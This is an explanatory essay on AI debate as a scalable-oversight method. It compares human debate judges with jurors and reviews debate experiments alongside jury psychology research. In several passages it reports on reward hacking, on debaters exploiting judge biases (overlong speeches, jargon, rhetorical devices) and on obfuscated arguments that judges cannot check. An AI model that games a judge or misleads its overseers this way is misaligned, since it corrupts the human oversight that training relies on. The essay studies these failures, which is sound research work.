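# What jury research predicts about human judges in AI debate

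## What is AI debate, and why compare its judge to a juror?

AI debate is a method of supervising AI systems. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a human judge who could not settle the question alone picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*. The judge's position is much like that of a juror, who also listens to two opposing sides argue about an unfamiliar subject and then gives a verdict. Psychologists have studied jurors systematically since the 1950s, and their findings suggest how debate judges are likely to decide and where they may go wrong.

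### The problem and the procedure

Developers of language models rely heavily on human opinion. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people say which of several answers they prefer, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and training pushes the language model towards answers with high predicted scores. This works as long as people can recognise a good answer. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda of the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model that writes code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. When raters cannot judge an answer well, training still rewards whatever they approve of. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, list flattery, bragging and misleading the user among the behaviours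 that tend to earn undeserved reward.

Irving and colleagues pictured the difficulty as a ladder. Some tasks a person can demonstrate. Others a person cannot perform but can judge, such as a robot's backflip. Higher up, even judging fails, because the answer has a flaw too subtle to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might have a hidden flaw of its own, and so on. Their proposal was to let two equally strong systems go on criticising each other until the dispute comes down to something the person can check. In its simplest form the procedure has five steps:

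1. Both systems see the question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won, under an instruction such as to pick whoever said the most useful true thing.
5. One side's win is the other's loss, and each system tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks, and if Alice has no answer, Bob wins. The judge's opinion could have changed with every statement. Irving and colleagues would therefore stop a debate only when a debater sees no way left to change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels sure.

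The debate follows one path through a very large tree of possible arguments. If both debaters are strong, each will have chosen its best arguments, so the outcome is evidence about the paths they didn't take. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go, where a novice cannot tell whether a professional's move is good but can count the score at the end.

They also give a mathematical version, in which q is the question and H is any check that the judge can carry out in reasonable time. A judge who inspects a single answer x can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) holds", the class called NP. If an opponent can reply with y, the form becomes "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) holds", which covers harder questions. As the number of turns grows, the method can settle questions in PSPACE, roughly everything a computer can solve with a reasonable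 amount of memory, however long it takes. So in theory, perfect debaters could lead a limited judge to the right answer on questions far too hard for the judge to answer alone.

But H in this argument is an algorithm. The one formal experiment in the 2018 paper also used a machine judge, an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It identified 59.4% of digits correctly when the pixels were chosen at random and 88.9% when two debating programs chose them.

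### How a verdict becomes a training signal

In training, the verdict serves as the reward. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, describe an example in which one copy of a model solves a mathematics problem, another copy criticises the solution, and a weaker model judges the exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes go to the solver, the solver receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25, and training makes behaviour that leads to higher rewards more likely. The judge in their example was a model, but the rewards would be calculated the same way with eight people. Since human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues suggested training another model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates.

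Debate can reward honesty even if the judge is sometimes wrong. If the judge errs at random in one debate out of five, the honest debater still gets an average reward of 0.8, against 0.2 for the dishonest one. Suppose instead that the judge errs just as often, but only when the dishonest side uses technical jargon. The dishonest side can then use jargon every time, win every time, and be rewarded for it. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to make a system safe. They expect random errors to average out over training, so the errors to worry about are systematic ones, for instance where a claim plays on human biases or emotions.

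In judge exploitation, which some papers call "judge hacking", a debater wins through a weakness of the judge without having the better case. Kenton and colleagues saw this in early runs that had no word limit. The critic's speeches grew longer and longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this. The researchers think debate training will probably produce exploitation unless the designers restrict the players.

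Irving and colleagues point out that after training, the developer can stop at step 2 and take the system's answer. Any habit the judge rewarded in training would then shape answers that no opponent challenges.

### The central assumption

The scheme rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this holds, telling the truth is the best strategy, because a liar's opponent has every incentive to expose the lie. They treat the claim as an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting.

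The honest debater has to be able to find the flaw in the other side's argument. Buhl and colleagues discuss "obfuscated arguments", which contain a flaw that neither debater could locate with any feasible amount of computing. The judge also has to recognise a refutation as one, or it won't win. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob's correct reply may depend on premises that the judge rejects.

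*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) is about this second part. Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. It leads judges who drop their biases once a debater points them out to better answers than they could have reached alone, but leads judges who welcome any argument for what they already think to worse ones. The best strategy for debating before the second kind of judge may be a malicious one. On this view, debate works when the judge's ability is above some threshold and fails when it is below. They call the threshold only an intuition, and did not know whether people are above it.

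Knowing how often people err would not be enough to answer this. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from UK AISI, considers a judge who is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions. Trained debaters influence what reaches the judge, so they could steer towards that small fraction. A catalogue of the errors and the conditions that cause them is more useful. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested for such errors directly. In the study, 369 people judged debates about detective stories. Rhetorical devices, taken together, moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

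Irving and Askell concluded that the field needed people who know how to study human judgement. Language models in 2019 could not hold a serious debate, so they proposed using human debaters instead, which makes the work a social science experiment that needs no machine learning. They wanted to know how well untrained people judge, whether good judges can be identified or trained, and whether groups do better than individuals. They had tried a few informal debates on theoretical computer science, though they did not offer these as data. In one, even the layperson who was present throughout believed the liar because they had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In a later debate, the judge could ask questions along the way, and everyone who judged it picked the honest side.

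Others have since responded to the call. UK AISI's agenda credits the 2019 essay for its list of problems about human raters, and a later paper from the institute, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, is titled *AI alignment is a human problem*. Researchers have now run experiments in which AI systems debate before human judges. The largest quoted here, with 507 participants, is reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026). The paper opens with a trial lawyers' maxim that the case is won or lost in jury selection.

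### How researchers test debate

An experimenter needs questions with known answers that the judge doesn't know, and debaters who know more than the judge. The hidden-text debate easily meets both conditions. The debaters can read and quote a passage, while the judge sees only the question, the two possible answers and what the debaters choose to say. Irving and colleagues describe this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more", because the debaters' advantage is access to the text rather than better reasoning.

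Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage weakens in experiments where the judge can see the passage. When the passage is hidden, some of the benefit may therefore come from debaters supplying evidence, with little improvement in how the judge weighs it. Carro and colleagues hid nothing from the judges and relied on a real gap in ability between judges and debaters. A strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, argued both sides of questions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and the judges were people with no expertise in them.

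In most such experiments, the researchers assign the sides, so one debater has to argue for the wrong answer. In the 2018 proposal, however, the debaters choose their own answers and may agree.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser is assigned the right or the wrong answer and argues for it to the judge, who can normally ask questions. If judges do better after a debate than after a consultancy, the opponent is the natural explanation. Elasky and colleagues also caution that an adviser who must defend an answer it would not itself give may be artificially weak, which would make debate look good by comparison. They prefer "open" consultancy, in which the adviser argues for its own answer. A reported gain over consultancy is less informative if you don't know which version the researchers used.

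### What jury researchers do

*Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) dates systematic research on juries to 1953, when the University of Chicago began its Chicago Jury Project. In 1955 the public learned that several real deliberations had been taped. The outcry led the federal government and most American states to close the jury room to researchers, and the project turned to mock juries, in which research participants decide a simulated or re-enacted case. Mock juries have dominated jury research ever since. Devine and colleagues found 206 studies of deliberating juries published between 1955 and 1999, of which 136 used mock juries. The rest used court records, interviews with former jurors, or field studies of real trials.

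In a typical experiment, the participants are students or local people eligible for jury service. They receive a case, usually as a written summary before 1985 and more often as audio or video since then. Everyone gets the same case except for one feature that the researchers vary, such as the strength of the evidence or the defendant's criminal record. Participants give a verdict, often with a rating of their certainty. If the study concerns groups, they also deliberate, typically for up to 30 minutes. If verdicts differ between versions of the case, that is evidence that the varied feature affected them. Devine and colleagues acknowledge that this control has a drawback, since researchers may not learn much about real juries from a simulated trial.

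Research on jurors, who each form their own view of a case, is a separate literature from research on juries, which discuss the case as a group and return a verdict. Devine and colleagues reviewed only the research on juries, partly because they judged the literature on individual jurors too large to review in full. A debate judge working alone resembles a juror before deliberation, so findings about deliberation apply only where several judges talk to each other.

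Usually nobody knows whether a real jury reached the correct verdict. *Jury Decision Making*, a short review by Bornstein and Greene (2011), describes three substitutes for measuring accuracy. Researchers can test whether jurors understood the trial judge's instructions, and scores below 50% are not uncommon. They can check whether jurors use the evidence they should and ignore what they should not. Or they can compare juries' verdicts with those of trial judges, who agree with juries roughly 75% to 80% of the time but are prone to many of the same biases. Bornstein and Greene assess juries fairly favourably. The evidence presented at trial influences verdicts more than anything else does, and jurors' errors follow familiar patterns of human judgement. If the same holds for AI debate, the stronger case should usually win, and biases should matter most when the two sides look evenly matched.

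In a debate experiment, by contrast, the researchers know the correct answer, so they can test whether a feature that changes verdicts in mock-jury studies also makes people wrong more often.

### The likeness, and what would count against it

Irving and colleagues themselves compared AI debate to argument in court, where experts explain details to people with no knowledge of the field. They thought that knowing when legal argument leads to the truth would help in designing debates.

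| | Jury trial | AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| Two partisan advocates | Lawyers for opposing parties | Two AI systems arguing for opposing answers |
| A lay decider | Citizens without legal training | A person who could not settle the question alone |
| Expert matters | Scientific or technical testimony | Questions beyond the judge's knowledge |
| A forced choice | A verdict for one party | One debater wins |

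The comparison is imperfect. Jurors usually decide as a group and under legal rules, and no lawyer practises on the same decision-maker as often as an AI debater does during training.

We can test how closely debate judges resemble jurors if the predictions are specific enough to fail. One such prediction is that judges who read the dishonest debater first will side with that debater more often than judges who read the same speeches in reverse order. An experimenter could swap the speeches and find no difference, whereas almost any result would fit the claim that debate judges have biases. Each finding about jurors needs to be restated as a specific prediction before we compare it with experiments in which people judged debates. Those experiments may support or contradict the prediction, but often nobody has yet run the one that would test it. Studies with AI judges, which make up much of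 the debate literature, can't fill that gap because the predictions are about people.

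## How accurate have human judges of debates been?

Human judges have picked the correct answer after a debate 51% to 88% of the time, depending on the experiment. Guessing would have given 50%, since they chose between two answers. The lowest and highest figures both come from debates about a story the judge could not read, so hiding the text can't explain the good results on its own, although it seems to matter a great deal.

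### From no effect to 84%

The early experiments took their questions from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts. On its hardest questions, people who could take their time with the text got the answer right, but most people who had only 45 seconds with it got the answer wrong.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues published two experiments with these questions in 2022. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, each side made its case once. *Two-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* added a single round of replies. People wrote the arguments because the language models of the time could not. Judges could also look at the text itself for 90 seconds. The arguments did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy in either experiment, meaning that any difference was small enough to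 be due to chance.

The next team to use the dataset, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), thought the rules were partly to blame. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, they suspected that judges learned about as much from 90 seconds of skimming as from the arguments, and so had little reason to listen to the debaters. The debaters also knew when the exchange would end, so a misleading claim in the last speech would go unanswered.

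They therefore hid the whole story from the judge and let the judge decide how long the debate should last. The stories were science fiction and averaged about 28,000 characters. Both debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. In each later round, the judge commented or asked questions, and each debater answered. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, up to 250 of them quoted from the story. The software highlighted genuine quotations in yellow, so the judge knew they came from the story.

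The judges gave probabilities as well as verdicts. If *p* is the probability that the judge finally puts on the correct answer, and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue, the score is

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*.

A judge who answers "50%" at the start and stops there scores −1. One who continues for two rounds and ends up 90% sure of the right answer scores about −0.25, while one who ends up equally sure of the wrong answer scores about −3.4. Over many debates, judges maximise this score by reporting how confident they really are and stopping once another round is unlikely to add much.

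All nineteen participants came from New York University. Twelve were undergraduates on its debating team, and most of the others belonged to the research team. They served as both debaters and judges over several months of 2023, and they learned the correct answer after each debate. In 154 debates between humans, the judges were right 84% of the time. In 96 consultancies with human advisers, they were right 74% of the time. If the two procedures were equally good, a gap this large would appear about one time in 25. Michael and colleagues used the debaters' ratings of how defensible the official answers were to estimate that even a judge with full knowledge of the story would score about 92.5%.

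The comparison was not perfectly controlled. Debates began in February but consultancies didn't begin until June, and the participants changed over that time. The significance calculation also treats the sessions as independent, although the same few people judged many of them. The researchers ran partial checks for these problems, but the difference between 84% and 74% still comes from two fairly small sets of sessions with one group of 19 people.

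Judges averaged −0.89 on the probability score in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. Judges in consultancies were right three times out of four, but on average they would have scored better by answering "50%" at the outset. The scoring rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and judges made them in debates too. When they were at least 95% sure after a human debate, they were right 88% of the time.

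Michael and colleagues also tested GPT-4 in place of the human debaters, with the same kind of human judge. Judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies, so having an opponent made no detectable difference. GPT-4 used far fewer quotations than the human debaters did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates had already been quoted. It was also bad at persuading judges of wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 adviser argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. When human advisers argued for the wrong answer, judges were right only 60% of the time. AI consultancy did well in 2023 partly because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, which may not be true of later models.

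Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, obtained a much better result with language models as debaters. They again used QuALITY questions, hid the story from the judge, and checked quotations with software. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they answered without one. Judging became more accurate when the researchers selected for more persuasive arguments, as one would expect if persuasion helps the honest side more than the dishonest one. The GPT-4 debates had raised doubt about whether machines could argue well enough for the method to work, and this result answered it.

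### Questions about the real world

In 91% of the New York debates, the judge's starting estimate was between 45% and 55%, because the questions were about science fiction stories the judges had not read. People already have opinions on many of the questions that AI systems might have to answer. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, deliberately chose a subject on which people had made up their minds. They screened 650 people online and kept 68, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed whether factual claims were true, such as one about how well homemade cloth masks block viruses compared with surgical masks. The paper also uses claims about climate change, but the figures here are for COVID-19.

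Two copies of GPT-4o argued for "true" and "false" over three rounds. Both cited reference sources, and the judge could question either copy. In 448 debate sessions, accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debate to 70.1% after it. In 448 consultancy sessions, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The ten-point difference in final accuracy is unlikely to be due to chance, although each judge took part in several sessions, so the sessions are not fully independent evidence.

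Consultancy barely changed overall accuracy because two large effects cancelled out. Combining Rahman and colleagues' figures for each kind of adviser shows that accuracy rose from 62% to 84% in the 218 sessions where the adviser argued for the correct answer, and fell from 61% to 37% in the 230 where the adviser argued for the wrong one. Judges followed an adviser who was arguing for the wrong answer about as readily as one arguing for the right answer. They changed their answers in more than a third of consultancies, compared with about a quarter of debates. Having an opposing debater seems to have made judges less likely to change their answers, and more likely to change them in the right direction when they did.

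Only some of the 507 participants recruited by Carro and colleagues judged a debate alone. The little-known topics included mirror life and exascale computing. One question concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned such flights, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the government paid for exploratory research and then decided the idea wasn't viable. Participants picked a statement and rated their confidence, read a debate in which each side had three turns of at most 100 words, and then answered again. They could not question the debaters and were told not to look anything up. Each person judged only one debate.

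Of the 92 people in this condition, 41.3% were right before the debate and 57.6% after it, a significant improvement. Among the 80 people in the consultancy condition, accuracy did not improve, going from 51.3% to 48.8%, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The two groups started ten points apart, partly because fewer of the debate judges already held the correct general view of their topic (51%, compared with 60% of the consultancy judges). This makes the gains hard to compare, because a group with more wrong answers has more to correct. And if some of the judges who were wrong had only been guessing, a second guess would by itself move the group's accuracy back towards 50%.

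How often judges changed their minds is a better guide, because it doesn't depend on how many were right at the start. Of the 54 debate judges who began with the wrong answer, 19 (35%) switched to the right one. Of the 38 who began with the right answer, 4 (11%) switched to the wrong one. Among consultancy judges, the two rates were 41% and 44%, which is roughly what we would expect if they had just guessed again, since people who guess again switch equally often in both directions.

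Even so, 57.6% is not far above chance. With 92 judges, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so this group's final accuracy is consistent with guessing, even though its improvement is statistically significant. Carro and colleagues also tested two other groups, whose members read debates in the same format and answered individually before discussing them. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, but neither gain was statistically significant on its own. Of the 324 people in all three groups, about 48% were right before the debate and 59% after it. The final figure is clearly better than chance, and a gain of about ten points is probably a fairer summary than the first group's sixteen.

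A fourth group of 89 read a debate on one question and then answered a different one about the same topic. For instance, after a debate on the American ban, the new question might be about a crash in 2000. In this group, 58.4% were right, almost the same as when people answered the question they had seen debated. Judges may therefore have learned something about the topic beyond which debater to believe, but the margin of error again includes 50%.

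### Detective stories with a known culprit

Liu and colleagues also hid the story from their 369 judges, using four short mysteries from a puzzle website. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The judges read six speeches, in which each side described the scene, then made its accusation, and finally answered the other side. Each person judged one debate after a short practice round and earned an extra 50 cents for naming the culprit. The study did not include consultancy for comparison.

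The subgroup results add up to 190 correct verdicts out of 369, or 51.5%. One side used one of the rhetorical devices being tested in 64 of the 68 debates. The devices do not explain the low accuracy, because they helped the honest side as often as the dishonest side, and judges were also right 51% of the time in the four debates without any.

Accuracy varied widely between the stories. Among judges who explained their verdict, 72% were right about a missing quarterback and 66% about a stolen necklace, but only 51% about a school trophy and 29% about a briefcase. The briefcase debate misled most of its judges, who accused an innocent porter. On the puzzle website, where readers have the whole story, 830 had voted the real thief guilty and 594 the innocent rival. With only four stories, a different selection could easily have moved the average accuracy up or down by ten points.

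The debaters also had little freedom. A language model had chosen two reasons for and two reasons against each suspect's guilt, and a plan set what each speech had to argue and which facts it could use. Rebuttals could not introduce new evidence, so if the plan left out the decisive clue, the honest debater could not produce it. The debaters were mostly putting assigned content into words rather than looking for their strongest arguments. The 51.5% is therefore better evidence of how people judge two evenly matched scripts than of how well debate works when the debaters are trying to win.

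### Why the results differ

The advantage of debate over consultancy varies much less than accuracy does. It was ten points with human debaters in New York (where accuracy after debate was 84%), ten on COVID-19 claims (70%) and nine among Carro and colleagues' single judges (58%), though the nine-point gap could be chance, given the small groups. The exception is the GPT-4 debates of 2023, where judges were two points less accurate after debate than after consultancy. So an opponent does seem to help a human judge, at least compared with an assigned adviser, though Elasky and colleagues warn that such advisers may be artificially weak. But the large differences in accuracy must come mainly from conditions that debate and consultancy share within each experiment.

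Hidden text is the most obvious of these conditions. When the judge knows nothing and the debaters have the whole story, almost anything accurate that they reveal is useful. The judge has a lot of room to improve and few existing beliefs to get in the way. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to change a belief they already hold. They offer this to explain why AI judges in their own experiments mostly gained nothing from debate. Those models probably knew many of the facts already and started with high accuracy, whereas the AI judges in Khan and colleagues' hidden-text debates started near chance.

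However, hidden-text debate does seem to do more than supply evidence. In the New York study, consultants quoted more than debaters did, revealing an average of 5.8% of the story per session, compared with 3.5% in a debate. Yet the debate judges were right more often. The passages they saw had been chosen by people with opposing aims. In 52% of the mistaken verdicts after consultancies, the judge had failed to get crucial evidence from a dishonest consultant, and an opponent would have had a strong reason to supply it.

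Verified quotations probably matter as much as the hidden text. If one debater says that a character lied and the other denies it, a highlighted line from the story can settle the dispute. Judges of the supersonic flight question had no verified quotations. One debater wrote that Concorde entered service in 1976. The other said that no reliable supersonic aircraft existed at the time, and that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who has heard of Concorde knows which debater is making things up, but anyone else has only the two assertions. The COVID-19 debaters were somewhere in between, since they cited sources but could not prove a citation on the spot, and their judges' accuracy was in between too. The detective debates also fit the pattern. The text was hidden, but the judge received it through the debaters' retellings, with nothing marked as a genuine quotation.

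The number of rounds explains only part of the difference in results between studies. It may well account for the null results of 2022, when the debates ended after one or two turns. But the New York debates lasted only 2.7 rounds on average, and all the later ones gave each side three turns. The differences in length don't look large enough to explain much either. Carro and colleagues' debates ran to at most 600 words, the detective debates to between 600 and 850, and the New York sessions to around 1,000. The New York debates were unusual because only the judge knew which round would be the last, and the judge could demand an answer to a particular point. Even there, judges often failed to use this power. In a third of the mistaken verdicts after debates (of which there were only about 25), they had stopped after a single round, or had changed their minds and ended the debate before anyone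 could respond.

The studies differ more in how much practice their judges had. The New York judges decided many debates, learned each time whether they had been right, and knew the dishonest side's tricks from having to use them. Half of them were right at least 90% of the time, and the best two made no mistakes in a combined 36 debates. The online participants in the two 2026 studies each judged only one debate. General experience with debates doesn't seem to be a substitute for this kind of practice. In the detective study, people who said they had often judged or taken part in debates were no more accurate than the rest. If practice helps, it probably has to be on the same task, with prompt feedback. But the New York judges were members of a university debating team, and may simply be better at this than most people. No experiment has trained one group of judges and left a comparable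 group untrained, so we can't rule this out.

Judges' existing beliefs affect both their initial answers and how much they change their minds. The COVID-19 judges were right 63% of the time before they read anything, so they had less room to improve than people who know nothing about a story, and changing their minds meant giving up a view they already held. Michael and colleagues list as a limit of their study that none of their judges had a strong opinion to overcome, and they warn that debate might turn out differently on political or ethical questions.

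The lower accuracy figures are more relevant to juries, because jurors usually serve once, get no feedback, and bring opinions about the world with them, much like the participants in the 2026 studies. The results loosely fit the expectation, drawn from Bornstein and Greene's review, that the stronger case usually wins. Judges did well where the honest side could prove its points and poorly where the designers had given both sides a similar supply of reasons. This is not a proper test of that expectation, because none of these experiments measured the strength of each case independently of the verdict. The studies also differ in several ways at once, so nobody can yet say how much of the gap between 58% and 88% is due to hidden text, verified quotations or practised judges.

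| Experiment | Questions | Debaters | Judges | Accuracy after debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues (2022), two experiments | Long texts, which the judge could skim for 90 seconds | People, one or two turns | People judging without questions to the debaters | No significant gain | Answering without the arguments |
| Michael and colleagues (2023) | Hidden stories, verified quotations | People, as many rounds as the judge wanted | 19 practised participants | 84% (154 debates) | Consultancy 74% |
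| Michael and colleagues (2023) | The same | GPT-4 | The same pool | 78% (87 debates) | Consultancy 80% |
| Khan and colleagues (2024) | Hidden stories, verified quotations | Language models | Non-experts | 88% | No debate 60% |
| Rahman and colleagues (2025) | COVID-19 claims, cited sources | GPT-4o, three rounds | 68 people with settled views, several sessions each | 70.1%, from 63.2% before | Consultancy 60.0%, from 61.4% |
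| Carro and colleagues (2026), single judges | Little-known science and technology, no hidden text | Claude Opus 4.5, three turns each | 92 people, one debate each | 57.6%, from 41.3% before | Consultancy 48.8%, from 51.3% (80 people) |
| Liu and colleagues (2026) | Hidden detective stories, no verified quotations | Language models following a plan, three speeches each | 369 people, one debate each | 51.5% | None (guessing gives 50%) |

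## Do judges make up their minds early and bend later arguments to fit?

Most people who judge a debate finish with the answer they started with. Judges kept their first answer in 74% of sessions in the COVID-19 debates of Rahman and colleagues, and 75% of single judges kept theirs in the study by Carro and colleagues. This is reasonable if the debate supported the first answer, but research on jurors suggests another explanation. People who have begun to favour one side tend to see new evidence as more helpful to that side than it is, which psychologists call predecisional distortion. A judge with this bias could read every speech on both sides and still mostly confirm a first impression.

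### How psychologists measure distortion

To tell from a juror's opinion of a witness whether the juror is biased, researchers need to know how the testimony looks to someone who favours neither side. *Predecisional Information Distortion* (DeKay, 2015) reviews two decades of this research and describes the usual procedure. Participants see the evidence one item at a time, rate how strongly each item favours either side, and say which side they prefer so far. A control group rates the same items without having to choose a side. The distortion is the gap between a participant's rating and the control group's average, counted as positive when it favours the side the participant currently prefers.

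Suppose the ratings run from 1 (strongly for the defendant) to 9 (strongly for the plaintiff), and the control group rates a witness's testimony 5 on average. A juror who leans towards the plaintiff and answers 6 has distorted the testimony by one point, as has a juror who leans towards the defendant and answers 4.

One objection is that someone who prefers the plaintiff may tend to believe that kind of witness anyway, in which case the rating explains the preference and not the other way round. DeKay describes an experiment that addresses this, in which people choosing between two apartments sometimes read the same description of both, such as "tasteful, newly renovated interiors". The description could not favour either apartment, yet people rated it as favouring the one they already preferred, and the size of this error helped to predict their final choice. Paying people for accuracy does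 not remove the bias, so the small bonuses that debate experimenters offer probably won't either.

### Distortion in mock trials

Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo, then at Cornell University, looked for the same bias in jurors. The American Psychological Association's *Jurors Distort Evidence to Favor Their Tentative Verdict* (2001) summarises their study. In the first experiment, 126 students read a mock civil case and 122 read a mock criminal one. All of them first watched a 20-minute video for prospective Wisconsin jurors, which warned against "hasty opinions or conclusions". As they read the opening arguments and witness statements, they marked which party each item favoured, which verdict they leaned towards, and how confident they were that this verdict would win in the end. In the second experiment, 148 people from the jury pool at a Wisconsin courthouse did the same.

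Some distortion appeared in 75% of the students and 85% of the prospective jurors. These percentages should be compared with 50% rather than zero, because even an unbiased juror's ratings would differ a little from any benchmark, and about half of such jurors would err by chance towards the side they preferred. The size of the distortion, which is more informative, was about twice as large among the prospective jurors as among the students, and in both groups it grew as people became more confident in their current favourite.

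Carlson and Russo suspected that the prospective jurors, who were older, arrived with firmer beliefs and so became confident sooner. This is a guess, because the two groups differed in other ways. If it is right, we should expect less distortion from the students and researchers who judged the New York debates than from the adults recruited online for the later ones.

Both prior beliefs and leanings formed along the way can distort how people judge evidence. In *The distortion of information during decisions*, Russo, Medvec and Meloy (1996) gave some participants a reason to prefer one option before they saw any evidence, and these participants distorted the evidence that followed. Participants who started with no preference developed one as they went along, and then distorted later evidence too.

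Pretrial publicity can give jurors a belief about a case before they hear the evidence. In *Understanding pretrial publicity*, Hope, Memon and McGeorge (2004) had 116 jury-eligible students decide a mock trial, some after reading negative publicity. Those who read it convicted more often and distorted the testimony more in the prosecution's favour. A statistical analysis indicated that the publicity affected verdicts through this distortion, so it seems to have changed how jurors understood the witnesses rather than just adding a reason to convict at the end. The researchers controlled who read the publicity but not who distorted the testimony, so this explanation is less certain than the effect on verdicts.

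Debaters are openly partisan, but knowing this may not stop judges from bending later arguments to fit an early view. In *Predecisional Information Distortion of Trial Evidence* (Marshall, 2015), participants first saw an item of evidence that strongly favoured either guilt or innocence, and some were told which side had supplied each item. The first item distorted their ratings of later ones whether or not they knew the source. It did not change their verdicts, but about 74% voted to acquit, and Marshall thinks a general reluctance to convict may have hidden any effect.

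### Coherence shifts

Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, compared students' ratings with their own earlier ratings of the same points. The students decided a libel case in which a software company, Quest, sued an investor, Smith, who had posted a negative message about Quest on an electronic bulletin board shortly before the company went bankrupt. Each side made six arguments. The two sides disagreed, for instance, about whether the message or bad management had caused the bankruptcy, and about whether the internet was more like a newspaper, which libel law covered, or a telephone system, which it did not.

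Before hearing of the case, the students rated the same points as separate questions about unrelated companies and policies. On a scale from −5 to 5, where positive numbers favour Quest, those who later decided for Quest averaged 0.37 and those who later decided for Smith averaged −0.20. After the verdict, the averages were 1.42 and −1.56. Holyoak and Simon call this a coherence shift, because each student's opinions on the separate points came to agree with one another and with the verdict. The 48 students in the main analysis split almost evenly, 26 to 22, but 75% of them rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

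Some of this agreement is reasonable. In *It Must Have Been Him*, a dissertation on coherence in legal decisions, Carbone (2015) gives the example of fingerprints, which rightly make a juror doubt a suspect's alibi. A debate judge who catches a debater in a lie should likewise be warier of that debater's next claim, and Michael and colleagues found that their judges usually were, without being told to punish lies. But the libel case also produced agreement that has no logical basis. Whether the message ruined Quest has nothing to do with whether the internet resembles a newspaper, yet the correlation between students' opinions on these two points rose from −0.30 to 0.53.

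The shift also came before the verdict. Holyoak and Simon told 30 of the students to wait for another judge's decision in a related case, and meanwhile asked them for a preliminary leaning and new ratings. They then announced that the other judge would not be deciding after all. Six students then changed sides. Among the other 24, the ratings had already shifted by the time of the preliminary leaning and didn't move much afterwards, so the students were not just justifying a verdict they had already given. Their average confidence rose from 3.4 to 3.9 out of 5 even though they had learned nothing new about the case.

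People may not notice that their views have shifted. In a smaller experiment, Holyoak and Simon asked students to recall the ratings they had given two weeks earlier, before the case. Those who had decided for Smith remembered an average rating of −1.32, but the actual average was −0.30. Quest's supporters remembered theirs accurately, and with only 18 students the difference could be chance. But the 306 mock jurors in Carbone's first study were also unaware of how their views of the evidence had shifted. Asking debate judges afterwards whether the opening speeches swayed them is therefore unlikely to reveal much.

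Carbone's study improved on the earlier method by randomising the order of the evidence, and it still found clear shifts. But Carbone found none when repeating the exercise with practising public defenders. Perhaps people who work with evidence every day are less susceptible, which would be encouraging for anyone hoping to train debate judges.

### What distortion would do to a debate judge

An invented example shows how a small bias can build up. Debaters A and B take turns giving two speeches each, starting with A. All four speeches are equally strong. Each of A's speeches should double the odds that A is right, and each of B's should halve them. An unbiased judge who starts at even odds therefore ends at even odds.

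Suppose a judge correctly doubles the odds on A after A's first speech, and so begins to lean towards A. From then on, the judge multiplies the leader's odds by 2.5 for a speech that supports the leader, but divides them by only 1.6 for one that opposes the leader. Each later speech then leaves the odds on A a quarter higher than it should.

| After | Odds for A, unbiased judge | Odds for A, biased judge |
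|---|---|---|
| A's first speech | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| B's first speech | Even | 1.25 to 1 |
| A's second speech | 2 to 1 | 3.1 to 1 |
| B's second speech | Even | Nearly 2 to 1 |

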